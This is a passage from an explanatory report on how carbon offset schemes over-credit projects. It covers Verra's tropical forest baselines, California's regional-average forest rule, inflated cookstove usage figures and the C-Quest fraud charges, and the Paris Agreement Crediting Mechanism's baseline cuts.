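| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) | 40 in nine countries | Lower at 34 | Not compared |
| West and colleagues (2023) | 26 sites in six countries | Some evidence of a reduction at 8 | 6%, or 10% as corrected |
| Tang and colleagues (2025) | 52 in 12 countries | Clearly lower at 21 of 66 sites | 13% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2026) | 36, of which 23 had comparable claims | Close to zero at most | 26% |
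| Swinfield and colleagues (2026) | 44, from six evaluations | Lower at 36 | 9% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because some studies counted credits and others counted hectares. A few very large projects also lower the totals. Swinfield and colleagues found that the projects together had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided clearing as the evaluations supported, but only about four times as much without the nine biggest issuers. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had saved more forest than they claimed.

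Swinfield and colleagues also examined where the excess came from, using the 17 projects with mapped reference regions. The median project claimed to have avoided losing 0.95% of its forest a year, while the independent estimate was 0.18%. The estimate rose to 0.64% when the researchers replaced the independent controls with the developers' own reference regions and measured clearing there by satellite. By this measure, the reference regions account for a large part of the excess. The developers' claims were still higher, so their forecasting models also inflated the result. After adjusting for differences between satellite maps, the researchers attributed about 78% of the excess to the models, but the sample is small and they describe the split as very uncertain.

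Developers controlled both causes, and may have made poor forecasts or picked the options that paid best. West and co-authors (2025) add that there was adverse selection, as among Indian wind farms, because projects tend to be in places where clearing is unlikely. Forest developers could also choose how to calculate the baseline.

### One regional forecast, shared out by risk

Verra released a replacement method, VM0048, in November 2023. It covers unplanned clearing, such as by farmers moving into a forest, but not land that its owner plans to convert.

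Under VM0048, the developer no longer chooses a reference region. Independent data providers calculate the average past clearing for a whole country or state and map the risk of clearing across it, using factors such as distance to roads, rivers and past clearings. *VM0048 after two years* (2026), a commentary by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, explains that each project receives a share of the regional total according to its risk. The baseline lasts six years instead of ten.

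Suppose a state has a million hectares of forest and loses 10,000 a year. The map assigns 8,000 hectares of that loss to the 200,000 hectares nearest to roads and farms, and the other 2,000 to the remaining 800,000. A 100,000-hectare project gets a baseline of 4,000 hectares a year if it lies entirely near the roads and farms, and 250 if it lies entirely in the remote part. A flat regional average, similar to the rule California chose for its forest credits, would give both projects 1,000, so the remote one would earn credits even if it did nothing. Because the baselines are shares of a fixed total, the state's projects also can't jointly claim to prevent more clearing than was expected in the whole state, which the old methods allowed.

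The change has been slow. Verra published the first provisional maps, for three Brazilian states, in December 2024 and later delayed several others, according to Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines*. By April 2026 it had final maps for Peru and five Brazilian states, but no project had received credits under the new method.

The first evidence is therefore a projection by Calyx Global, which applied the new maps to 15 established Brazilian projects and estimated that they would earn about 40% fewer credits on average. Almost half could lose at least 50% of their credits, and some could lose 90% or more, while a few would gain slightly.

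A 40% cut is much smaller than the over-crediting the independent studies found. A project that had claimed four times as many credits as it should have would still claim 2.4 times as many after the cut. These 15 projects may have been less over-credited than most, since Tang and colleagues found that Brazilian projects did better than average. Calyx Global also reports that the new maps agree closely with its own risk assessments.

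Developers have found a way to delay the change. All 97 existing projects must switch when they next have their results verified, but only once the maps for their region have been available for six months. A developer who files earlier can use the old baseline for one more round. Of five Peruvian projects seeking verification, only three will use the new maps, and of four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia, probably none will. Some developers may have filed early because they needed the money, but the projects with the most to lose from the new maps have the strongest reason to do so.

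VM0048 still lets the developer choose the figure for carbon stored in each hectare, so choosing 600 tonnes instead of 500 would raise the credits by 20%. The developer also measures the clearing inside its own project. The maps assign a well-guarded reserve at the edge of farmland the same risk of clearing as any other forest there.

The regional total is still forecast from past clearing, so it will be too high wherever clearing is falling, as it was in Brazil after 2004. Swinfield and colleagues note that clearing in regions without a scheme has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. If governments tend to join when they expect clearing to fall, or allow more clearing before they join, the total will be systematically too high. These would be the same problems of adverse selection and baseline manipulation that arise with developers.

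Swinfield and colleagues would drop the forecast and issue credits only after comparing each project with similar forests over the same years. Developers would then know less in advance about how many credits a saved hectare would earn, which could make it harder to raise money. Someone could also deliberately clear the comparison forest to make a project look better. West and colleagues (2025) favour such comparisons but warn that results can depend on the method and that no single method is definitive. Verra already uses comparison areas in VM0045, a newer method for managed forests, but VM0048 still relies on a forecast.

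## Forest credits in California and the regional average baseline

California's rules removed most of the choices that let tropical forest developers inflate their baselines. The state caps emissions from large polluters, which produce about three-quarters of the state's total, and lets them cover part of their obligations with credits from forests across the United States. The limit was 8% of a company's emissions until 2020 and 4% from 2021 to 2025, and it is 6% from 2026 to 2030. Most of the credits come from "improved forest management", in which owners promise to log less or let trees grow older.

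Any forest owner could claim that they would have cut down every tree without credits, and nobody could prove otherwise. The journalist James Temple, who investigated the programme with ProPublica, explains that California responded by judging all projects against the same standards. A standardized baseline like this covers a whole class or region of projects, instead of being estimated for each one.

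### How the rule works

California's baseline is an amount of carbon standing in the forest, so a lower baseline earns more credits. *California's Compliance Offset Program* (California Air Resources Board, 2021) describes the procedure. The owner measures the carbon in the trees and then models 100 years of growth and logging without credits, within legal and financial limits. The average stock over those 100 years is the baseline. If the forest starts with more carbon per acre than the average for similar forests in the region, the baseline can't fall below that average, which is called "common practice". The Board calculates it from the US Forest Service's sample plots.

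The owner receives credits immediately for the carbon already standing above the baseline, and later for growth. Suppose a 10,000-acre forest holds 150 tonnes of carbon dioxide an acre, and the regional average is 120. If the owner models logging the forest down to that average, it earns 300,000 credits at the start, before deductions. If it then grows by one tonne an acre each year, it earns another 10,000 a year.

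The regulator deducts some credits for leakage and measurement error. Owners typically contribute another 17% to 19% to an insurance reserve like Verra's, and they must monitor the forest for 100 years after receiving credits.

The regional average was meant to be a floor for baselines, but in practice it became the usual baseline. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, found that 89% of the projects they analysed had baselines within 5% of the regional average. One project's documents describe using an optimization method to get as close to it as possible. Some owners may have planned to log that heavily, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them did. By September 2020, credits for carbon already standing in forests made up 63% of all credits in California's programme, including non-forest credits, so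 the programme depends heavily on whether the averages are right for the forests that join.

### Averaging rich forest with poor

The Southern Cascades region of California and Oregon contains both Douglas fir, which averages about 120 tonnes an acre, and ponderosa pine, which grows on drier ground and averages about 60. Suppose a region is half fir and half pine, so its average is 90. The owner of an ordinary fir forest can claim 30 credits an acre at the start. The owner of an ordinary pine forest gets none, but owes nothing for being 30 tonnes below the average. If neither owner planned any change, the scheme issues 30 false credits for every acre of fir, even though the average is accurate and nobody has lied. The fir owner is in the same position as the cleanest of the five plants in the earlier example.

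The real region combines three zones, and the regulator used a single average of 121.8 tonnes an acre for their mixed conifer forests.

| Forest Service zone | Average carbon, tonnes of CO₂ an acre | Starting credits for an average acre, before deductions |
|---|---|---|
| M261B, wetter, in the west | 150.5 | 28.7 |
| M261A, drier | 120.6 | 0 |
| M261D, drier | 100.6 | 0 |

Badgley and colleagues mapped the projects and found them clustered in the wet western zone. The rules stated that merging zones would not change an average by more than 10%, but the merged average is 19% below the western zone's own.

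The regional boundaries came from the Climate Action Reserve, a private registry that had drawn them for the voluntary market. Projects could have clustered in the west without anyone planning it, because developers looking for the forests with the most starting credits would have ended up there.

### Recalculating the averages

Badgley and colleagues then estimated how many credits each project would have received with a more suitable average. They took each project's mix of tree species from its documents and matched it to a forest type, using a program trained on the Forest Service plots. They averaged the carbon in plots of the same type and region, and recalculated the credits as if each owner had again chosen the lowest baseline allowed.

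They had enough data for 65 projects, which had received 102.1 million starting credits. They estimate that 30.0 million of these, or 29.4%, were excess, after subtracting the shortfall at projects that had received too few. The 90% confidence interval runs from 20.5 million to 38.6 million. At the market price of the time, $13.67 a credit, the excess was worth about $410 million.

One project in the Southern Cascades, mostly tanoak and Douglas fir, received about 136,000 excess credits, half its total. The regulator had compared it with a regional average that included ponderosa pine, which stores less carbon.

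The most extreme case was a conifer forest in New Mexico that enrolled as pinyon and juniper woodland, a category for which the rules then gave an average of zero. It earned 4.4 million starting credits, though it held less carbon than comparable conifer forest. The regulator later raised the average to 8.74 tonnes an acre. The 4.4 million credits equal about a seventh of the net excess, so this error doesn't explain most of the excess.

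A few projects on the northern coast seem to have earned too few credits when compared with tanoak forest, which holds less carbon than the regulator's redwood and Douglas fir average. These projects contain a lot of tanoak, which often takes over after companies log the more valuable redwood and Douglas fir. If the conifers grow back, the tanoak comparison will have been too generous to the owners.

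The 30 million covers only errors in the averages. The calculation assumes that every owner would have logged their forest down to the lowest level allowed, as they claimed, so credits for forests that nobody intended to log would add to that total.

### Did owners change how they managed the land?

Several groups of researchers have tested that claim by comparing enrolled forests with similar ones. Coffield, Vo and colleagues (2022), in *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits of California forest carbon offset projects*, studied the 37 projects in the state. They used satellite-based maps of carbon from 1986 to 2017 and of logging from 1986 to 2021 to compare the projects with private forest within two kilometres, private forest across the wider region, and land matched on temperature, rainfall and productivity. Three of the researchers had also worked on the recalculation.

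On the coast, where most of the projects are, carbon was already rising by 1.0% to 1.1% a year before the scheme began, both on enrolled land and in the surrounding forests. Much of this growth was probably recovery from heavy logging in the 1950s to 1970s. A baseline that stays flat for a century credits the project with this recovery.

Two large timber companies appear to have chosen their land in opposite ways:

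- Sierra Pacific Industries enrolled or proposed land that it had logged about 27% more than its other Californian forests from 1986 to 2012. Young, recovering forest grows quickly and earns credits for that growth.
- Green Diamond enrolled land where tanoak, which has little timber value, held 35% of the carbon and redwood 4%. On its other land the shares were 18% and 25%.

One of the coastal projects that Badgley and colleagues counted as under-credited also belongs to a timber company and is rich in tanoak. The regional average used as its baseline may have been too strict, but if nobody wanted the timber, the project should have earned few or no credits.

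Coffield and colleagues also compared management before and after enrolment at the 16 projects that had started by 2014. Carbon growth slowed at 12 of them, and logging did not fall on most project land. Slower growth is weak evidence by itself, since owners earned most of their credits for not logging and growth was slowing outside the projects too. The logging comparison is stronger evidence, but it covers only seven to nine years of a 100-year commitment, and satellites detect clear-cuts better than light thinning.

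In 2023 another group extended the logging comparison to 90 projects in 24 states. These forests held 27% more carbon than their regional averages, and satellite records from 1985 to 2020 showed that they were logged less than the surrounding regions in 31 of 35 years. On average, 0.16% of project land was disturbed each year, compared with 0.22% of land in the regions. The researchers then matched points inside and outside the projects on features such as slope and distance to roads and sawmills. They found no significant change in logging overall in the first three or five years after enrolment.

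Logging clearly fell only on land owned by timber investment firms. Their forests started closest to the regional averages, with about 16% more carbon, so the credits seem to have changed behaviour most where owners had the least extra carbon to sell. Non-profits and land trusts, which owned about a third of the projects, logged slightly more after they enrolled. They may have been thinning the forest so that it stores more carbon later.

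Price may explain some of this. According to the researchers, under most economic models an owner would need more than $50 a tonne to delay a harvest, but California's credits sold for less than $20. Owners who could make good money from logging had little reason to join, while those with no plans to log could collect the credits at little cost. In *Are Carbon Offsets Actually Working?*, an interview from the Public Policy Institute of California, one of the researchers said they had found very little evidence that most projects changed forest management.

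In the newest test, *Selection and Over-Crediting in Forest-Based Carbon Offset Projects*, Song, Aldy and colleagues (2025) used ground measurements from Forest Service plots in 20 northern states. They obtained the plots' exact locations, which let them check forests without relying on the owners' figures. They compared 34 projects in California's scheme and 28 in the voluntary market with matched plots outside any project.

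In the California projects, carbon had been rising relative to the matched plots for more than a decade before enrolment, but it stopped rising afterwards. In the voluntary projects, it had been falling but jumped after enrolment, though the data can't show whether the gain lasted. The Forest Service measures each plot only every five or six years, so the results after enrolment are uncertain.

The payment rules give owners a reason to sort themselves this way. California projects received 85% of their credits at the start, and voluntary projects received 29%. An owner with a full forest therefore does better in California's scheme, and an owner with a depleted forest does better in the voluntary market, where most payments come later. Song and colleagues simulated the two choices and reproduced the real pattern only when they assumed baselines with twice the observed rate of logging.

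### The regulator's defence

The California Air Resources Board disputes the 30 million figure in its 2021 paper, arguing that the recalculation tests only the regional average and ignores the legal and financial limits that owners must include in their models. But those limits could only have restricted logging and so raised a baseline above the floor, and nearly all the baselines ended up at the floor.

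A second objection is that finer categories leave fewer plots to average, so the new figures could be unreliable. This is a fair criticism of the results for individual projects. The estimate for one spruce forest in Alaska, for example, ranges from about 199,000 credits too few to 871,000 too many. But for the programme as a whole, even the low end of the range is 20.5 million excess credits. The regulator also objects that the recalculation did not use its separate averages for good and poor growing land, which could change the results for some projects.

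The dispute is also about what "additional" means. In a letter printed in ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations. We Respond*, the regulator argued that any carbon above the baseline is additional, and that courts had upheld its definition and methods. ProPublica replied that the researchers had assumed every project was fully additional and had criticized only the averages. The court rulings that let the regulator use its definition don't establish whether the owners would have logged without the credits.

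The strongest argument for the rule is that a well-stocked forest may not stay that way. Pacific Forest Trust's *"Massive Over-Crediting" of California's forest offsets?* (2021) makes this point with the example of the Pacific Lumber Company, which logged its redwoods much faster after a takeover in the 1980s. For a century, an enrolled owner can't do that without losing the credits. Tests covering a few years can't measure this protection, so some credits that look false now may turn out to be real. But buyers can use the credits to emit more today, while the logging the credits are supposed to prevent might have happened decades from now or not at all.

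### What a better average could fix

California's rule limits what any one owner can gain by exaggerating. Nobody can claim credits for avoiding the loss of a whole forest, and one owner's forecast can't change the regional average. But adverse selection remains, because owners decide whether to enrol and know which trees they have, how well the land grows them and whether they meant to cut them.

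Finer averages would reduce the errors that come from mixing different kinds of forest, but they need more data. In one part of coastal Alaska, the regulator issued more than 9.5 million starting credits based on 79 sample plots, and splitting those plots by species would leave very few in each group. Badgley and colleagues accept that some forests might have to be excluded because there is too little data to compare them with.

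Even a perfect average for each species would not identify the owners who never planned to log. Coffield and colleagues, like Swinfield and colleagues, suggest comparing each project with similar forests over the same years. This comparison would still credit an owner who would have logged less than the neighbours anyway. Song and colleagues estimate that setting baselines from how owners actually managed their forests would solve the over-crediting, but that fewer owners would join and the scheme would cut emissions less.

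### Changes by 2026

The regulator revised the protocol in 2014 and 2015, when it updated the averages outside Alaska, but kept the method. In 2021 it promised another update after its 2022 climate plan. It held a workshop that November, and The Climate Trust, which develops carbon projects, reported in *CARB forest offset crediting is conservative* (2022) that the presentations had supported the averages. According to Mason (2026), the state's offset protocols had gone a decade without a scientific update by August 2026.

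*California should end its emissions offset program, researchers say* (Mulkern, 2025) reports that two professors at the University of California, Berkeley, urged lawmakers in 2025 to take up the programme's failings. The legislature kept the programme but passed two laws that affect it. One, SB 840, requires the regulator to report on offsets by the end of 2026 and to update every protocol by January 2029 and again in 2034. The regulator has continued to issue forest credits, including nearly half a million to one project in March 2026, according to Carbon Pulse's *California more than doubled DEBs issued YtD with latest forestry offset issuance* (2026).

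The other law, AB 1207, puts offsets inside the state's budget of emission allowances instead of adding them on top. In 2026, CFCC, a forest carbon industry coalition, welcomed the regulator's efforts to clarify how that will work. If the regulator withdraws an allowance for each credit used, total emissions stay within the cap even if every credit is false, though buyers may still pay for forest protection that changes nothing.

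## Cookstove credits and inflated usage figures

Cookstove projects earn credits by replacing open fires and simple charcoal burners with stoves that need less fuel or that burn gas, ethanol or wood pellets. The company distributing the stoves chooses half a dozen of the figures used to calculate its credits, whereas California's rule leaves a forest owner few to choose. Most of the company's figures describe kitchens that no regulator visits. By May 2023 private registries had issued about 79 million credits for these projects, according to *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024).

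### Five figures multiplied together

The number of credits depends mainly on how many stoves the company handed out, how many are still in use, how much cooking has moved to them, how much fuel households burned before, and what share of their wood is cut faster than it regrows. This last figure, the non-renewable share, matters because where a forest regrows as fast as people cut it, new growth reabsorbs the carbon from cooking fires, so burning less wood does little for the climate.

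In the table below, a company overstates each figure by 20%.

| Figure | True | Reported | Credits so far, as a multiple of the right number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoves handed out | 10,000 | 12,000 | 1.20 |
| Share still in use | 50% | 60% | 1.44 |
| Share of cooking moved to the new stove | 50% | 60% | 1.73 |
| Wood burned before, tonnes a household a year | 4 | 4.8 | 2.07 |
| Non-renewable share | 30% | 36% | 2.49 |

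Suppose the new stove halves the wood needed for a meal, and burning a tonne of wood releases 1.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide. On the true figures, the project saves 5,000 tonnes of wood a year, of which 1,500 tonnes are non-renewable, so it earns 2,625 credits. On the reported figures, it earns about 6,530. If the company also claims that the stove saves 60% of the wood instead of half, the project earns about three times as many credits as it should.

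An auditor checking any one figure would find an error of 20%, which a household survey can easily produce by accident. Multiplying five figures that are each about 56% too high is enough to give a ninefold excess.

Some methods magnify errors further because they subtract one fuel measurement from another. A household that burned 4 tonnes of wood a year before the project and burns 3 tonnes now has saved 1 tonne. If the company puts the earlier figure at 4.8 tonnes, the calculated saving is 1.8 tonnes, so a 20% error in the baseline inflates the credits by 80%.

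### Recalculating 51 projects

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues examined 51 projects that had received 40% of the credits issued under five cookstove methods. The projects were in 25 countries. The sample consisted of the largest projects in the 15 countries with the most credits, plus ten smaller ones chosen at random. For each project, the researchers reproduced the developer's calculation exactly. They then replaced its inputs with figures from published research, one at a time and all together, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times to allow for uncertainty in those figures.

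| Input | What projects used | What the researchers used | Over-crediting from this input alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoves still in use | 86% | 58% | 1.4 times |
| Meals cooked on the new stove | 98% | 52% | 1.4 times |
| Meals that also used the old stove | 2% | 68% | 1.1 times |
| Non-renewable share of wood | On average 3.0 times the published estimate | Published local or national estimates | 1.7 times |
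| Fuel burned | Survey results, defaults or measurements | The same, kept within a plausible range | 1.4 times |
| Wood needed to make a tonne of charcoal | 4.8 tonnes or more | Measured emissions from making charcoal | 1.5 times |
| Emissions from each fuel | Often too low | A recent database of cooking fuels | 0.6 times |
| Extra cooking on a cheaper stove | Usually ignored | 22% off the savings | 1.0 times |

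With every input corrected, the 26.7 million credits issued to these projects correspond to about 2.9 million tonnes of real reductions. The projects had received 9.2 times as many credits as they should have (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5). The same approach gives 5.2 million tonnes of real reductions for all 55.3 million credits issued under the five methods.

The figures in the last column multiply to only about 4.6, but the combined error can be larger when different projects get different inputs wrong. Suppose two projects have 100 credits each, and one overstated its stoves in use fourfold while the other overstated its non-renewable share fourfold. Correcting only the stoves leaves 125 credits in total, as does correcting only the non-renewable share, so each error seems to inflate the total 1.6 times. Correcting both leaves 50 credits, so the original total was four times too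 high, whereas multiplying the two separate figures gives only 2.56.

One input lowered the number of credits. The CDM does not credit avoided deforestation, so its cookstove methods treat a household as if it would otherwise have burned fossil fuel, which emits less than wood. The inputs that favoured developers outweighed this effect.

The corrections rely on field studies of similar projects rather than the same ones, and the results vary widely. The share of meals cooked on the new stove ranged from 16% to 85%. A well-run project might therefore come close to the figures it reported, but an average of 98% across projects is much harder to believe. The corrections also omit or barely adjust for several problems, including whether families would have bought a better stove anyway, so the true excess may be larger.

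### How each method measured use

The size of the error depended heavily on how a method measured stove use. AMS-II.G, a CDM method that private registries also accept, lets a developer ask households whether they used the new stove in the past week or month. A household that says yes counts as having used it all the time for the whole crediting period of one or two years, with a discount if it also reports using the old one. The developer hires the interviewer, and people tend to give the answer they think a visitor wants. Earlier research found that this tendency can double reported use.

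Gold Standard's main method, TPDDTEC, requires staff to weigh the fuel a sample of households burns over several days. This is better evidence, but people use the new stove more while somebody is watching, so the researchers cut the use recorded in these tests by up to 53%. They did not adjust the usage figures from Gold Standard's newest method because it uses meters or fuel sales records for every household.

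| Method and stove | Evidence of use | Times over-credited | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMS-II.G, firewood | Survey | 23.5 | 0 to 49.3 |
| AMS-II.G, charcoal | Survey | 21.0 | 12.7 to 29.4 |
| Gold Standard simplified, firewood | Survey | 19.8 | 2.5 to 37.2 |
| TPDDTEC, firewood | Weighed fuel and survey | 8.9 | 0 to 26.9 |
| TPDDTEC, charcoal | Weighed fuel and survey | 8.6 | 4.5 to 12.8 |
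| TPDDTEC, bottled gas | Weighed fuel and survey | 5.9 | 0 to 16.3 |
| AMS-I.E, ethanol | Survey | 5.4 | 3.2 to 7.6 |
| Gold Standard metered, pellets | Meters or sales records | 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.4 |

The metered method was the most accurate. It measures the energy a household uses on the new stove and calculates how much wood the old stove would have needed for the same cooking. Its remaining errors come from the non-renewable share of the wood and from extra cooking, which it credits as if the family would have done it on the old stove. But this result is based on three projects that had not yet earned any credits, so it shows the method's expected accuracy.

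The same comparison shows that much of the over-crediting was avoidable. A meter can record whether a stove is on, and some developers kept records of fuel purchases but didn't use them in their calculations. Estimates of the non-renewable share had been published for eight years, yet every project used a higher figure from a CDM default or calculation tool. The rules allowed these choices, and the auditors accepted them.

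### Replies and tighter rules

Developers attacked both the study's method and its recommendations. Channel 4 News (2024) reported that C-Quest Capital had signed an open letter objecting to Haya's methodology and that its founder, Kenneth Newcombe, dismissed the criticism as "flawed" in an interview. The broadcaster had found broken and unused stoves in a Malawian village where C-Quest worked. Newcombe said his staff had visited and found far fewer.

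Gill-Wiehl and colleagues had also urged the market to fund only stoves that meet the World Health Organization's definition of clean, which rules out most wood and charcoal stoves. Roth, Masera and colleagues, a group of stove specialists that includes a director of the developer Hestian, welcomed the scrutiny but objected to this recommendation in *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues acknowledge that families have to keep buying fuel for clean stoves, which makes these stoves the hardest to keep using. ABC News' *Carbon credit financing emerges as Africa's biggest bet for expanding clean cooking* (2026) reports that credit income helps make cleaner stoves affordable for millions of low-income households. That is a good reason to fund the stoves, but it doesn't show that each credit represents a tonne of avoided emissions.

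In 2022, the CDM's technical panel had already lowered its default for the wood needed to make a tonne of charcoal from six tonnes to four, and raised its default efficiency for old wood stoves from 10% to 15%. For a new stove with 30% efficiency, the change in stove efficiency reduces the calculated fuel saving from two-thirds to half. But most credits on the market came from earlier versions of the rules.

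In early 2025 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which awards a quality label to credits that meet its general standard, approved three cookstove methods, each with conditions. They are the metered method, version 4.0 of TPDDTEC, and VM0050, a new Verra method (ICVCM, *Integrity Council approves three cookstove methodologies among latest decisions*). One condition is that projects either take the non-renewable share from a computer model of how woodland regrows or use a cautious default (ESG News, *Global Carbon Standards Body ICVCM Approves Three Clean Cookstove Methods*).

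The Council rejected AMS-II.G, AMS-I.E and Gold Standard's simplified method. As a result, nearly all existing cookstove credits can't carry the label unless their projects change method, according to a news report on changemakr.asia. In a 2025 press release, Gold Standard nevertheless presented the decision as confirming its projects' integrity.

Carbon Market Watch's *ICVCM hits on promising recipe for cookstoves methodologies* (2025) praised the rejections but argued that TPDDTEC and VM0050 still did not address some sources of over-crediting. The study's figures partly support that concern, since improving only the non-renewable share would reduce a ninefold excess to about fivefold. According to Gold Standard, the Council later also approved TPDDTEC versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1, again with conditions.

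Verra requires every cookstove project to use VM0050 for reductions made from 2027. Developers may also recalculate some earlier credits under it, according to Verra's *Transitioning and Labeling*. Meters are spreading faster than VM0050 is being phased in. changemakr.asia's *Cookstoves with SIM cards are reviving a contested carbon credit* describes the arrival, after a sharp fall in new cookstove credits, of stoves that send usage data over the mobile phone network.

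Disputes continue under the new UN scheme. I am Renew's *Korean Utilities Have 6.4 Million Tonnes of Risky Cookstove Credits* (2026) reports that a UN body cut one project's credits by about 40%. In December 2026, critics of a UN-approved project in Myanmar told reporters that it may be "systematically over credited", because it is in a conflict zone and auditors had checked it remotely. The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026) reports that a UN review is expected in February.

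### Falsified surveys at CQC

Newcombe resigned from C-Quest (CQC) in early 2024, and that June the company's new managers disclosed wrongdoing that went beyond choosing favourable inputs. On 2 October 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Newcombe and Tridip Goswami, who ran the company's carbon accounting, with fraud (*U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*). Jason Steele, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty the same day and is cooperating with prosecutors.

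According to the indictment, surveys in August 2021 of two projects in Malawi and two in Zambia found about half the emission reductions the company had expected. Newcombe wrote that this was "a disaster for us". Goswami concluded that the only option left was to "revise" the results, and the three men arranged for an outsider to fill in false survey forms.

Prosecutors also allege that staff repaired or rebuilt broken stoves in the survey samples and then reported them as working. Cheating this way takes little work because the sample determines the credits for every stove. If a company has installed 10,000 stoves and an inspector finds 40 broken in a sample of 100, the company should earn credits on 6,000. By repairing those 40, it can claim credits on all 10,000.

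Prosecutors declined to charge the company because it had reported itself, cooperated and agreed to cancel the improper credits. Verra reviewed 22 of the company's projects and cancelled 5,004,915 excess credits.

The case against the two men has barely moved, and no court has convicted either of them. A judge postponed the trial in December 2024 while Newcombe had cancer treatment (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024). In August 2025 the judge declined a government request to speed the case up, and the next hearing slipped to 2026 (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health*, 2025). As of August 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *United States v. Newcombe* listed nothing after the indictment.

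The prosecutors and Verra both measured the fraud against the registry's formula, so they counted only the credits that CQC would not have earned with honest data, about 5 million. The study's estimate for the five methods implies an excess of about 50 million. The two totals may overlap, since CQC was earning credits in the same years, but most of the 50 million came from defaults, surveys and calculations that the rules permitted. If the indictment is accurate, CQC's executives had to falsify their surveys because the real ones showed the shortfall. A developer who asked only whether a family had used its stove in the past month might never have found the shortfall, and could have claimed the credits legally.

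## The baseline rules of the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism

The Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, the successor to the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), approved its first credits in 2026. A Supervisory Body runs it, as the Executive Board ran the CDM, and a panel of experts prepares its methods. The Body wrote its general rules before it approved any methods, so it could take the CDM's record into account. The biggest change is that baselines must be cut by an amount that grows every year.

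### How the cut works

UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, in force since May 2025, allows three starting points for a baseline. A method can use the emissions of the best technology that is available and affordable locally, the average emissions of the best performers among comparable sites (the top 20% at most), or the site's own actual or historical emissions. The CDM had three similar options, but whoever proposes a method must now justify the choice. A host country can also require the best-technology option for a sector, and the historical option is for cases with little data on similar sites.

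Historical baselines are the easiest to inflate, so they take a cut in the first year. The minimum is:

adjusted baseline = historical emissions − 10% × (historical emissions − project emissions)

Official descriptions make this rule sound stricter than it is. UNFCCC's *Key Rules Agreed for Credible Climate Project Crediting under UN Carbon Market* (2025) gives the example of a baseline 10% below business as usual. Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tonnes a year and a project would cut that to 60,000. With a baseline 10% lower, at 90,000 tonnes, the project would earn 30,000 credits. But the formula subtracts only 10% of the 40,000-tonne reduction, so the baseline is 96,000 tonnes and the project earns 36,000 credits. The rule therefore removes 10% of the credits, and lowers the baseline by 10% only if the project eliminates all emissions.

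The cut is larger when the data are poor. If the factory's emissions are so uncertain that the 95% confidence interval reaches down to 85,000 tonnes, the baseline is 85,000 tonnes.

After the first year, the cut must grow by at least 1% of the first-year baseline annually, whichever starting point the method used. Projects with small reductions lose a larger share of their credits as a result. If an efficiency project reduces emissions from 100,000 tonnes to 90,000, it earns 9,000 credits in the first year, 8,000 in the second and none in the tenth. A project that eliminates all 100,000 tonnes earns 90,000 in the first year and 81,000 in the tenth. The Supervisory Body can waive the annual increase where it would eliminate the credits, but not for historical baselines.

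The developer must also estimate business as usual, meaning the emissions expected without the project. The method must use the most cautious of the plausible scenarios and assume that all laws are enforced. The method then reduces this estimate by at least 10% of the gap between business as usual and the project's emissions. The crediting baseline must be lower than this reduced estimate. The developer repeats the comparison for each crediting year with updated figures and uses the lower number. Under the CDM, an error in a baseline could last for seven or ten years.

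UNFCCC's *Application of the requirements of Chapter V.B (Methodologies)*, adopted in October 2024, makes an exception for poor households by allowing a baseline above business as usual where people can't meet basic needs such as lighting and heating. A village with little electricity has few emissions to cut, so without the exception it would earn almost no credits from a solar plant. But the baseline then includes emissions that the village would not have produced, at least not soon, while the buyer of the credits does emit more.

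### What the cut can repair

If a landfill has a historical baseline of 100,000 tonnes a year and its operator installs equipment that destroys all its methane, it would earn a million credits over ten years under the old rules. The minimum cuts under the new rules reduce that to 855,000. Whether this is too many depends on what the landfill would have emitted without the credits.

| Emissions without credits, tonnes a year | Real reductions over ten years | Credits with a fixed baseline | Credits after the minimum cuts |
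|---|---|---|---|
| 95,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 | 855,000 |
| 85,500 | 855,000 | 1,000,000 | 855,000 |
| 60,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 855,000 |
| 0, because the operator would have installed the equipment anyway | 0 | 1,000,000 | 855,000 |

The cut makes up for a baseline that is up to about 17% too high. That would have offset the 15% by which refrigerant factories may have raised their HFC-23 baselines through extra production. It would do little about the cookstove projects in the previous section, which received on average 9.2 times as many credits as they should have, and would still have received 7.9 times as many after a cut of this size.

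The business-as-usual check could correct an inflated baseline for the landfill that would have emitted 60,000 tonnes, because the baseline would have to be below 54,000, but only if someone first discovers the 60,000 figure. A law requiring landfills to capture gas is easier to find than an operator's private plan to install the equipment. If the operator would have installed it anyway, business-as-usual emissions are zero and the project should earn no credits, but the regulator learns this only if the additionality test works.

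A uniform cut can also offset false credits across a whole scheme. If baselines are otherwise accurate, the minimum cuts over ten years would offset the credits from non-additional projects, as long as those projects claim no more than 14.5% of all credits. Among wind farms in India, those that would have been built anyway received 52% of the credits.

The cut also affects which projects join. The power plant in the earlier investment example cost 100, earned 12 a year from electricity and 2 from credits, and needed about 13.4 to reach its benchmark return of 12%. It can lose 30% of its credit income and still go ahead. If it loses 40%, its return falls to about 11.8% and nobody builds it. An owner who expects to earn 14 from electricity alone will build either way and collect whatever credits are available. Deeper cuts therefore reduce the credits each false project receives, but they can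 raise the share of projects that are false.

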